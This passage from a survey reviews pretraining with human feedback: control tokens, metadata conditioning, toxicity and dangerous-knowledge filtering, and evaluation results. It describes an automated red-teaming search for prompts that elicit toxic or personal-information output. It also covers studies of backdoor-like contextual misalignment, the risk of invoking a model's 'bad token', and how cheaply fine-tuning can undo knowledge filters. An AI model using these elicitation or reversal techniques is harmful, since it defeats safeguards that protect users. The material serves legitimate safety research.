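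Google used control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2 as a follow-up that got good results by adding tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training dataset, notes that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API but did not report the threshold or the unit of text that it scored. Google also described the control tokens in too little detail for others to reproduce the method. PaLM 2 is still the clearest case of a commercial developer disclosing the technique. Developers of more recent commercial models do not appear to have reported using good and bad tokens in pretraining.

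*Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023), from the non-profit group LAION, proposed putting descriptive tags and a short synopsis before each training example, like the content warnings on fan-fiction sites. LAION wanted labels that the public could read, which would let auditors inspect the values built into a model. They cannot do this with a private reward model. For its first models, LAION further trained existing base models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on tagged text, rather than pretraining new ones. The note shows that different tags can produce a helpful or an unhelpful chatbot, but it reports no measurements.

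### Source addresses and quality grades

Labels can come from a document's metadata instead of a scorer. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the source site's web address in front of every document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched one trained on 50% more text, with both averaging 56.7 over ten benchmarks. Scrambled addresses also worked, so the benefit seems to come more from grouping documents by source than from what the addresses mean.

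After training, the developer can also express a preference by choosing which source the model should imitate and putting an address from that source before the text to be generated. With a Wikipedia address, the model's toxicity score was several times lower than that of a standard model without an address. On a test of common sense, an address from 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 53.6%, while one from a trivia site raised it to 60.9%.

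Good and bad labels probably do not speed up learning the way source URLs can. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full URLs let a model reach in 60 billion tokens the performance that normally took 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that other kinds of metadata can help too, but only if they are fine-grained, and a label with only two possible values is about as coarse as a label can be.

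Quality labels can still improve results if the developer uses them at generation. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade documents on a five-step scale. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with grades only on mathematics and code, and its benchmark average rose from 43.1 to 48.7. In related runs that began from a partly trained model, the improvement almost disappeared when they left out the label at test time. This fits the Bayesian account, in which the label selects the better part of what the model has learned and doesn't have to make it learn faster.

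A model trained with labels can do worse when they are missing. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses throughout training and then tested the model without them, it scored 28.8% on one set of science questions, compared with 42.7% for a standard model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggests an explanation, based on experiments with artificial grammars. A model that always gets the label has less practice at inferring the kind of text, and does worse when a prompt is too short to make that clear. The 1% of unlabelled sentences, NVIDIA's partial labelling and Gao and colleagues' unlabelled last stage of training all give the model that practice.

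### The bad mode

The main objection to conditional training is that the model also learns to produce bad text on request. Anyone who can insert the bad token gets the kind of output described in the right-hand column of the table above, where insults are twice as common as in ordinary text.

How bad this mode can be depends on the threshold. Since $p(\text{bad}\mid x)$ is at most 1, Bayes' rule sets a limit:

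$$p(x\mid\text{bad})\le\frac{p(x)}{p(\text{bad})}$$

If 95% of sentences have the bad label, a perfectly trained model would write toxic sentences after the bad token at most 1.05 times as often as they occur in the training text overall. NVIDIA's toxic label applied to about 4% of samples, which raises the limit to about 24 times. A strict threshold withholds the good label from much acceptable text, but it keeps the model's output after the bad token close to an ordinary model's. Real models may exceed the limit. Researchers in the 2023 comparison saw a tendency to toxic text after the bad token, but they did not systematically compare it with output after the good token.

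The objection is stronger when conditional training is compared with filtering than with ordinary pretraining, because an ordinary base model has learned the same bad text and needs no special token to produce it. It is most serious for personal information. A conditionally trained model learns from a sentence containing a phone number at full weight, as under MLE, and the good token only makes the model less likely to produce the number.

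A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse the bad token as input. If it publishes the parameters, it needs a stronger safeguard. One proposal is to delete the token from the vocabulary and the parameters before release, so an attacker would have to rediscover its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. Another is to block the corresponding direction in the activations, the model's internal state, which might also stop other inputs from having the same effect.

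Nobody appears to have published a test of either proposal on a conditionally trained model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is somewhat encouraging for the second. It reports that more toxic training data made toxicity easier to remove by adjusting the model's internal state, but the study did not use control tokens.

The closest evidence on deleting the bad token is discouraging. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a base model with 120 billion parameters and trained the model on documents about AI systems that behave badly only in the context named by that token. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice, with the token in the instructions. When tested without the token, it gave bad advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the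 documents. But the rate was 51% when the instructions mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, and 38% when they mentioned "sandbox mode". The token was absent from all these tests, so deleting it would not have changed the results. The experiment is only loosely comparable to conditional training, because the documents explained in English what the token meant, whereas a bad token gets its meaning only from the sentences that follow it.

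A model can learn to behave badly in a particular context even without a special token. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip. In conditional training, hostile language in a prompt could similarly trigger bad behaviour, because it often precedes bad sentences in the training text.

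Castillo and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping labels out of the text. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate network that processes the labels and passes them to the part that generates text. No information flows back to the label network, so the words of a prompt cannot directly overwrite a label. Instead of good and bad, the model uses 844 labels for features of the upcoming text, derived from the internal state of another language model. This also avoids having to decide before pretraining which preferences will matter.

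They tested the design by steering replies towards a chosen concept while an attacker added text to the prompt to remove it. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, Mancelle-3B lost 2 of 37 concepts. A conventional model of similar size, fine-tuned to follow the same kind of steering from its prompt, lost 21 of 47. These tests measured whether a concept survived, not whether the replies were safe. Labelling also takes about half as much compute as pretraining if the model reads each document only once. The separate channel does not protect a model whose parameters are public. Attacks that directly altered the internal state weakened the steering about as much as they weakened other methods, and anyone who runs the model can set the labels.

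## The 2023 comparison of five pretraining objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared filtering, unlikelihood training, reward-weighted regression (RWR), advantage-weighted regression (AWR) and conditional training. For each of three tasks (avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information and following Python's style guide), they trained one model with each objective and one with plain MLE. All 18 models used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Each trained on 3.32 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount for a model of this size according to a published scaling rule. The study also compared these models with ones that received the same feedback only late in training.

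### Measuring unwanted output and general ability

To measure unwanted output, the researchers had each model generate 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens. The models received no prompt, except that the model trained with conditional training was given the good token. The researchers then graded the samples with the same scorer they had used on the training text, and averaged the results to get each model's misalignment score. For toxicity, this score is the average probability that a sample is toxic. For the other tasks, it is the average number of detections or style violations per character.

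General ability is harder to measure, because models this small fail many tests. The researchers mainly relied on each model's KL divergence from the much more capable GPT-3. They drew $N=4{,}096$ texts of up to 64 tokens from GPT-3 and computed

$$\hat{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{GPT-3}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}$$

Lower values are better. If a model gives every token in a 64-token text half the probability that GPT-3 gave it, that text contributes 64 × log 2, or about 44 nats. For Python, the researchers replaced GPT-3 with a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code.

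"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" reports that measuring a model's distance from GPT-3 detects severe failures such as repetitive text, but acknowledges that this measure favours models trained with MLE. GPT-3 was trained with MLE on internet text, so it produces insults and names about as often as they appear in that text, and a model that avoids them is further from GPT-3.

The size of this bias depends on how common the unwanted text is. Suppose one GPT-3 text in 100 contains an insult, and a safer model makes each such text 1,000 times less likely. Each of these texts then adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, but the average rises by only 0.07 nats. If 80 texts in 100 contain the name of a person or place, and the model makes each of them 1,000 times less likely, the average rises by more than 5 nats. The measure is therefore fairer for toxicity than for personal information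 or Python style, because names are common in ordinary prose and small style violations are common in ordinary code.

### Results by objective

On toxicity, the MLE model had a misalignment score of 0.0141 and the conditionally trained model 0.0011, about 13 times lower. If every sample were either plainly toxic or plainly harmless, these scores would correspond to about 58 toxic samples out of 4,096 for MLE and about 5 for conditional training. To assess the worst samples, the researchers estimated the highest score to expect among 25 samples, and again found reductions of up to an order of magnitude.

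For personal information, conditional training reached 0.0013 detections per character, or about one every 770 characters. The detector counts every person, place and organisation, so this model had learned to name them rarely. For both conditional training and filtering, the misalignment score fell throughout training with no clear sign of levelling off, so more data might have lowered it further.

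The researchers used the Pareto frontier to compare the methods on both measures at once. A method is on the frontier if no other method does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. Conditional training was the only one of the five on the frontier in all three tasks. On toxicity, it had both the lowest misalignment score and the smallest divergence from GPT-3. Filtering was the only method to achieve a lower misalignment score than conditional training on any task, and it did so only on Python style.

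The small divergence on toxicity is surprising. Only about 5% of sentences had the good label, so a perfectly trained model would never produce most ordinary sentences after the good token, and its divergence from GPT-3 would be infinite. The real model presumably learned to avoid clearly toxic sentences but not to distinguish a 0.05% chance of toxicity from a 0.06% chance. If so, the method worked well partly because the model learned the labels imperfectly.

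Filtering had the lowest or second-lowest misalignment score in every task, but it diverged the most from GPT-3 on personal information and Python style. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on the other two tasks. RWR and AWR had only slightly better misalignment scores than MLE and diverged considerably more from GPT-3.

### Searching for prompts that elicit bad output

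Samples without a prompt don't show what a hostile user could get from a model. Korbak and colleagues therefore automated red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, to write the attacks. The search began with a pool of prompts, which came from a collection of challenging sentence openings for toxicity and from the researchers themselves for the other tasks. It then repeated three steps for ten rounds:

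1. The model under attack replies to each new prompt 512 times, and the average badness of the replies becomes the prompt's score $u$.
2. The program draws four prompts from the pool, with weights proportional to $\exp(u/\beta)$. For toxicity, $\beta$ was 0.1, so a prompt that scores 0.5 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.1.
3. InstructGPT receives these four prompts as examples and writes 20 new ones, which go into the pool.

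The researchers ran the whole search ten times for each model and task. Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust. On toxicity and personal information, the average score of the prompts in the pool was up to ten times lower for conditional training than for MLE, even after ten rounds. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity but the least robust on personal information, where it had no clear advantage over MLE.

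Every method kept getting worse as the search went on, and none had clearly levelled off after ten rounds. A longer search would probably have found more damaging prompts for all of them. The researchers also tuned the search to draw the worst possible output from the MLE models, so an attack tuned against conditional training might have narrowed that method's lead.

The averages also hide some very effective prompts. The researchers published examples of the worst ones they found, with the average badness of the output for each:

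| Task | Worst listed prompt, MLE | Worst listed prompt, conditional training |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal information | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Python style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On toxicity, conditional training was clearly better here too. On personal information, its worst prompt was more damaging than MLE's. That prompt was a list of five made-up email addresses, and the replies contained about one detection for every 17 characters, so they must have been almost entirely more addresses. The good token did not stop the model from continuing such an obvious pattern. The detector does not distinguish between addresses from the training data and invented ones, so this result doesn't measure how much real information the model would leak.

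The Python figures are even harder to interpret because the scorer graded the prompt together with the reply. The worst prompt for conditional training was a line of code beginning `A=1;B=2;C=3`, which contains many style violations before the model adds anything.

### Tests of ability and variety

The researchers also gave the models more conventional tests, including LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. This usually requires understanding more than the final sentence. Conditional training was slightly more accurate than MLE in both the toxicity and the personal information experiments. Most other methods were less accurate than MLE, especially in the toxicity experiments, where unlikelihood training did very badly. The robustness of unlikelihood training to hostile prompts may therefore come partly from a poor grasp of language, since a model that cannot follow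 a conversation is also less likely to write an insult that fits it.

GLUE is a collection of text classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The researchers fine-tuned each model on eight of these tasks separately, so the results measure how useful the pretrained model is as a starting point, regardless of the text it generates by itself. The table gives average scores and the number of training sequences in each pretraining batch.

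| Pretraining objective | GLUE, toxicity models | Batch size | GLUE, personal information models | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 | 64 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 | 64 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 | 64 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 1,024 | 72.7 | 64 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 1,024 | 70.1 | 64 |

Conditional training stayed within a point of MLE in both columns. Unlikelihood training and AWR scored slightly higher than conditional training on personal information, but the differences are no larger than the variation between repeated fine-tuning runs. RWR scored 58.2 on toxicity, compared with 53.4 for a model with no pretraining, so RWR's pretraining had achieved very little.

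The table also suggests that the comparison put the two reweighting methods at a disadvantage. They lost 6 and 14 points in the toxicity experiments, where their larger batches meant fewer parameter updates. On a task where all methods used the same batch size, RWR lost 2 points and AWR none. Other settings also differed between the two tasks, but training conditions probably explain part of the poor result on toxicity.

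Conditional training did relatively poorly on HumanEval, which tests whether short programs written by a model work when run. The researchers measured how many problems each model solved at least once in 10 attempts and in 100 attempts. MLE generally did better than the methods that used feedback, and only filtering matched it, at 100 attempts. Filtering, RWR and AWR all did at least as well as conditional training, and unlikelihood training did worst.

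This contradicts the main measure of ability, KL divergence from Codex. By that measure, filtering lost the most ability on Python, yet it was the best of the five methods at writing programs that work. A likely reason is the bias described above. Codex learned from ordinary code, which contains style violations, so a model that writes tidy code will diverge from it even if its programs are just as good. The trade-off curve for Python therefore probably makes filtering look worse than it is and conditional training look better.

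The researchers checked 2,048 samples from each text model for variety and repetition. Conditional training, and to some extent filtering, reduced the variety of vocabulary compared with MLE but barely increased repetition within a sample. Unlikelihood training, RWR and AWR preserved variety but slightly increased repetition. None of the methods made a model collapse into repeating a few phrases.

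### Weaknesses of the design

The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the results, so a model could get a good score by learning the scorer's mistakes. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) showed how much such mistakes can matter. The researchers reduced toxicity in a 1.4-billion-parameter model, partly by filtering its training data with the Perspective API classifier, and then asked people to rate the output. After the strongest interventions, people disagreed with the classifier about most of the samples it scored as very likely to be toxic. Of the flagged samples from the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% contained the word "gay", which suggests that the classifier was often reacting to the word itself.

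People did rate the filtered model as less toxic overall. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity rating of its replies fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in White-aligned English. The 2023 improvement on toxicity is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. At a misalignment score of 0.0011, false alarms could account for much of the remaining measured toxicity. Korbak and colleagues may have reduced such errors by using a version of Detoxify trained on comments collected to study bias against particular groups, but they reported no human ratings of their samples.

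They also chose the thresholds and other settings of the five methods using the same two measures they reported as the main results. This gives the five methods an advantage over MLE, which has no such settings. This advantage could hardly produce a 13-fold difference, but it makes small differences less reliable. The reported error margins cover repeated fine-tuning and repeated attacks but not repeated pretraining, so it is unclear how much the results would change with a different random start.

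The models were very small even for 2023, and they were base models with no training as assistants. The experiments can show whether such a model writes insults or email addresses, but not whether a conditionally trained assistant would refuse to help with a crime, or keep refusing after a company had adapted the assistant to its own work.

The researchers used Python style as a proxy for code quality, but the model trained with conditional training wrote tidier code than the MLE model and solved fewer HumanEval problems. A developer who wants working programs would need a scorer that runs them, but a single line of code usually can't be run by itself.

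The researchers list falsehoods first among the problems with imitating internet text, but none of the three tasks tests for them. A scorer can detect the faults that are tested, such as an insult, a phone number or a missing space, from the text alone, but labelling a sentence as false requires facts about the world. Conditional training's success in reducing toxicity is therefore weak evidence that it would make a model truthful.

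### Later and larger studies

The best-supported finding is that labelling toxic text reduces toxicity more than mild filtering does, with little loss of general ability. Prabhumoye and colleagues extended their comparison to models with 8.3 billion parameters, 67 times the size of those in the 2023 study. Labels reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts by 69.5%, compared with 19.6% for filtering. Accuracy on general benchmarks rose by 0.7% with labels and fell by 0.1% with filtering. But they used the same classifier to label the text and to grade the output, which is also the main weakness of the 2023 study.

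Results from their smaller models also suggest that filtering works better on parts of documents than on whole documents, which Korbak and colleagues filtered. In a model with 357 million parameters, removing whole toxic documents reduced the chance of a toxic continuation by 4.6%, while replacing toxic passages of 2,000 tokens with harmless ones reduced it by 16%. The second method also kept the amount of training data constant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering smaller units. Still, a more precise filter might have compared better with conditional training in 2023.

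Gao and colleagues repeated the 2023 toxicity test on models with 1.6 billion parameters, using the same number of samples, sampling settings and version of Detoxify. Adding a Wikipedia address to the prompt reduced toxicity severalfold in the model trained with web addresses as labels. It also reduced toxicity in a standard model, but by a smaller amount, so part of the effect came from the prompt rather than from training with labels. The study supports the general mechanism of conditional training, but it does not test labels based on a scorer's judgement.

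Strict filtering also has drawbacks in larger models. Welbl and colleagues had already found that keeping only the least toxic 22% of documents lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9% in their 1.4-billion-parameter model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and measured the share of harmful requests they complied with after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Training on only the safest text raised this share from 38.8% to 43.8%. The result is compatible with the low toxicity of filtered models in 2023, because a model can comply with a harmful request politely. But it shows that a good misalignment score on toxicity doesn't reliably predict how an assistant will behave.

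*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, noted that little research had examined how pretraining with human feedback scales with model size, preference complexity or the amount of feedback. Larger conditional models have appeared since then, including one with 8 billion parameters from Gao and colleagues, but its labels were also web addresses rather than grades from a scorer.

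Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison of five objectives or the ten-round search for hostile prompts on larger models, or to have checked whether RWR and AWR still fail there and whether unlikelihood training is still unusually robust on toxicity. The results for good and bad labels on personal information and code style also still come only from models with 124 million parameters. This is a serious gap for personal information, because larger models memorise more of their training text, and conditional training leaves all of that text in the data.

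## Removing harmful text from large training sets

Developers filter training data for two different reasons. Some want to prevent bad behavior, such as insulting users. For this purpose, it does no harm if the model learns what an insult is. Others want to keep dangerous information, such as how to make a weapon, out of the model entirely, so that even a determined user can't extract it.

Filtering that makes a model better behaved is poor evidence that it has also removed dangerous knowledge, and vice versa. A polite model can still explain a dangerous procedure, and one that is eager to help with an attack can get every fact wrong. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that behavior and knowledge also depend on the training data in different ways. Rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes requires no precise knowledge, whereas a particular scientific fact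 does and comes from a small subset of documents. If this is right, removing those documents can keep a model from learning the fact, but a model trained without insults will still be able to produce them.

### Toxic text can make toxicity easier to correct

Toxicity filters may even make a model harder to correct later. Li and colleagues tested this by adding toxic text to training data. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They added 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the mixture in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so a loss of clean text could not explain the results. They trained two models on each mixture, each on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

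Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model represents far more concepts than its internal state has dimensions. If each concept corresponds to a direction in that state, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of concept $i$. An entanglement of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares its line with another concept. With $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least $\sqrt{(N-M)/((N-1)M)}$.

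In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, this limit is 0.43, and most concepts ended up at around 0.8. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and their entanglement dropped sharply when the researchers made them more common. Toxicity is rare in a cleaned dataset, so its direction may overlap with that of something common and harmless, in which case suppressing one would damage the other.

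The billion-parameter models showed a similar but modest effect. For each of a model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic text from the head's activity. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan data than with none. More of the heads also yielded highly accurate classifiers, which matters more for correction. In 2021, Welbl and colleagues had found that a toxicity classifier performed worse when built on the internal state of their most heavily filtered model than on that of the unfiltered model. The F1 scores, which count both misses and false alarms, were 0.73 and 0.78 respectively.

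Li and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts are collections of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and the scores run from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both the toxicity scores and the loss.

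| Correction | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% | RealToxicity, clean | RealToxicity, 10% | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
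| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic after any of the corrections. The DPO result matters most in practice, because DPO is a standard part of post-training. Strong steering brought toxicity close to zero but badly damaged the model. Loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the model gave the correct next token a little over half its former probability on average. The benefit of steering was greatest at 10% 4chan data and shrank beyond that.

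The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Without steering, about 80% of the attacks succeeded on each model. With strong steering, 46% succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the other. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

These results are evidence against removing all toxic text, but they do not show that developers should add more. C4 is unusually clean. According to Welbl and colleagues, 0.6% of its documents are toxic, compared with 4.3% in the data used for GPT-2, so a less filtered dataset may already contain enough toxic text. The benefit also depends on someone applying a correction. If a developer publishes the base model uncorrected, users get the more toxic version.

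Other evidence suggests that filtering does little to reduce a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues had found that training on only the safest text backfired after benign fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the same models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning. Attacks using prompts with a few examples of bad behaviour also succeeded.

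### Whose text the filters remove

Toxicity filters also discard harmless text, and more of it from some groups than from others. Welbl and colleagues measured this by comparing how well filtered and unfiltered models predicted various kinds of text. The unfiltered model did about equally well on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened predictions of this text the most. Tweets in African-American English were already harder to predict than tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

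*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) traces this kind of bias to the labels that toxicity classifiers learn from. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse is also aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately often in toxic comments. A classifier trained on these comments learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

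Xu and colleagues studied four methods of detoxifying GPT-2 after pretraining. One method raised perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. These measurements do not directly describe pretraining filters, but a pretraining filter that uses a classifier with the same bias will have the same problem. Labelling text instead of deleting it may not solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues expected models that generate text from labels to show similar biases, because if text about gay people is rarely labelled good, the model learns to avoid the subject.

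More recent audits show that the problem persists. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods described there. The filters reduced harmful content but made vulnerable groups even less visible in the data. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four filters more closely, two word lists and two trained classifiers, using sentences from about 100,000 web documents.

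Of the four filters, a list of sexual terms that developers had used to clean C4 performed worst. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, this list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people, and 99.3% of those that mentioned Central Americans. The two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans. A list of racial and misogynist slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people. The choice of filter therefore matters a great deal, and crude word lists can be much worse than classifiers.

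The researchers also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide which to remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This figure is rough because there were only two readers and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The filters also missed a lot of harmful text. Of the sentences that passed all four filters, a separate safety model classed 2,948 as toxic or demeaning.

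Quality filters, and not only toxicity filters, may remove a group's language from training data. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, examined a billion-parameter model trained on Dolma, an open dataset that its developers had filtered for both toxicity and quality. The model was worse at predicting slang terms from sentences that the quality filter rated poorly, but its ability to predict a term had no significant correlation with the toxicity scores of sentences containing it. Replacing only the toxicity filter might therefore do little to preserve such language.

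### Removing dangerous knowledge

The case for filtering is stronger when the aim is to keep a model from learning dangerous information. Conditional training leaves the dangerous text in the data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) warn that users might extract what the model learned from that text with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

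O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest of the public experiments on language models. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They measured this with questions that serve as a harmless proxy for such knowledge. Their filter first searched every document for listed terms. In one version, it then passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which used less than 1% of the training compute. The stricter version removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the smaller set used at the end of training.

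The original multiple-choice test could overstate what a model knew, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scored each answer separately, without seeing the others. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

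The team also tried training on documents with false information about the same topics. This brought no clear benefit beyond filtering and often improved the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Chen and colleagues, at Anthropic, reported a much smaller effect. They filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model they describe only as medium-sized. Accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because random guessing would score 25%, and the model's margin above that shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on code, prose and general knowledge did not fall significantly. The unfiltered model knew so little about these dangerous topics that the experiment is weak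 evidence of what filtering would do to a more capable model.

In Anthropic's preliminary tests of classifiers, the most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. Anthropic instead used it to double-check documents flagged by a small fine-tuned classifier, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on weapons knowledge than one trained without any filter. The preliminary tests had used artificial documents, which probably differed too much from real web pages. Because a classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether the filter works, developers also have to train a model on the filtered data.

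### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Dropping whole documents is an imprecise way to remove knowledge, because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2 learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages, and a document filter would have had to discard all those pages to prevent it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to test for dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

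A classifier marks each token as medical or not. In the simpler variant, loss masking, the training objective becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $h_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other. The model never practises predicting medical tokens but still sees them as context for the words that follow. The stricter variant, removal, also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model does not see them at all.

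The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods had a stronger effect in larger models. On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects. When Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of the two filters on smaller models, token filtering always reduced biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

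A model still has to respond sensibly when a user brings up a subject that was filtered from its training data. Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes this harder to teach, as Li and colleagues' results might suggest, by training their models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. After token removal, a model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Document filtering worked badly because the model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

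Rathi and Radford's explanation also accounts for the different results on toxicity. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words it was never trained on. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a hostile way, so recognising it requires training on such text. As the explanation also predicts, they found that the filtered models could separate medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer therefore could not easily teach them different rules for different parts of the removed subject.

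### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can train it further, so filtering protects a published model only if the missing knowledge is hard to put back. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards they compared withstood. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

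Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for the same kind of filter when they compared it with unlearning, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal state on a chosen subject. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The two studies differ in model size, subject and the methods they compared with filtering, so the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not hold elsewhere. Chen and colleagues left the question to future work.

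Even a large relative advantage can be small in absolute terms. Stephen Casper, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". *Deep Ignorance* itself is more cautious and concedes that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues. They estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in compute if suitable data were available. Their own experiments used models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed viral proteins from the training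 data. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the entries.

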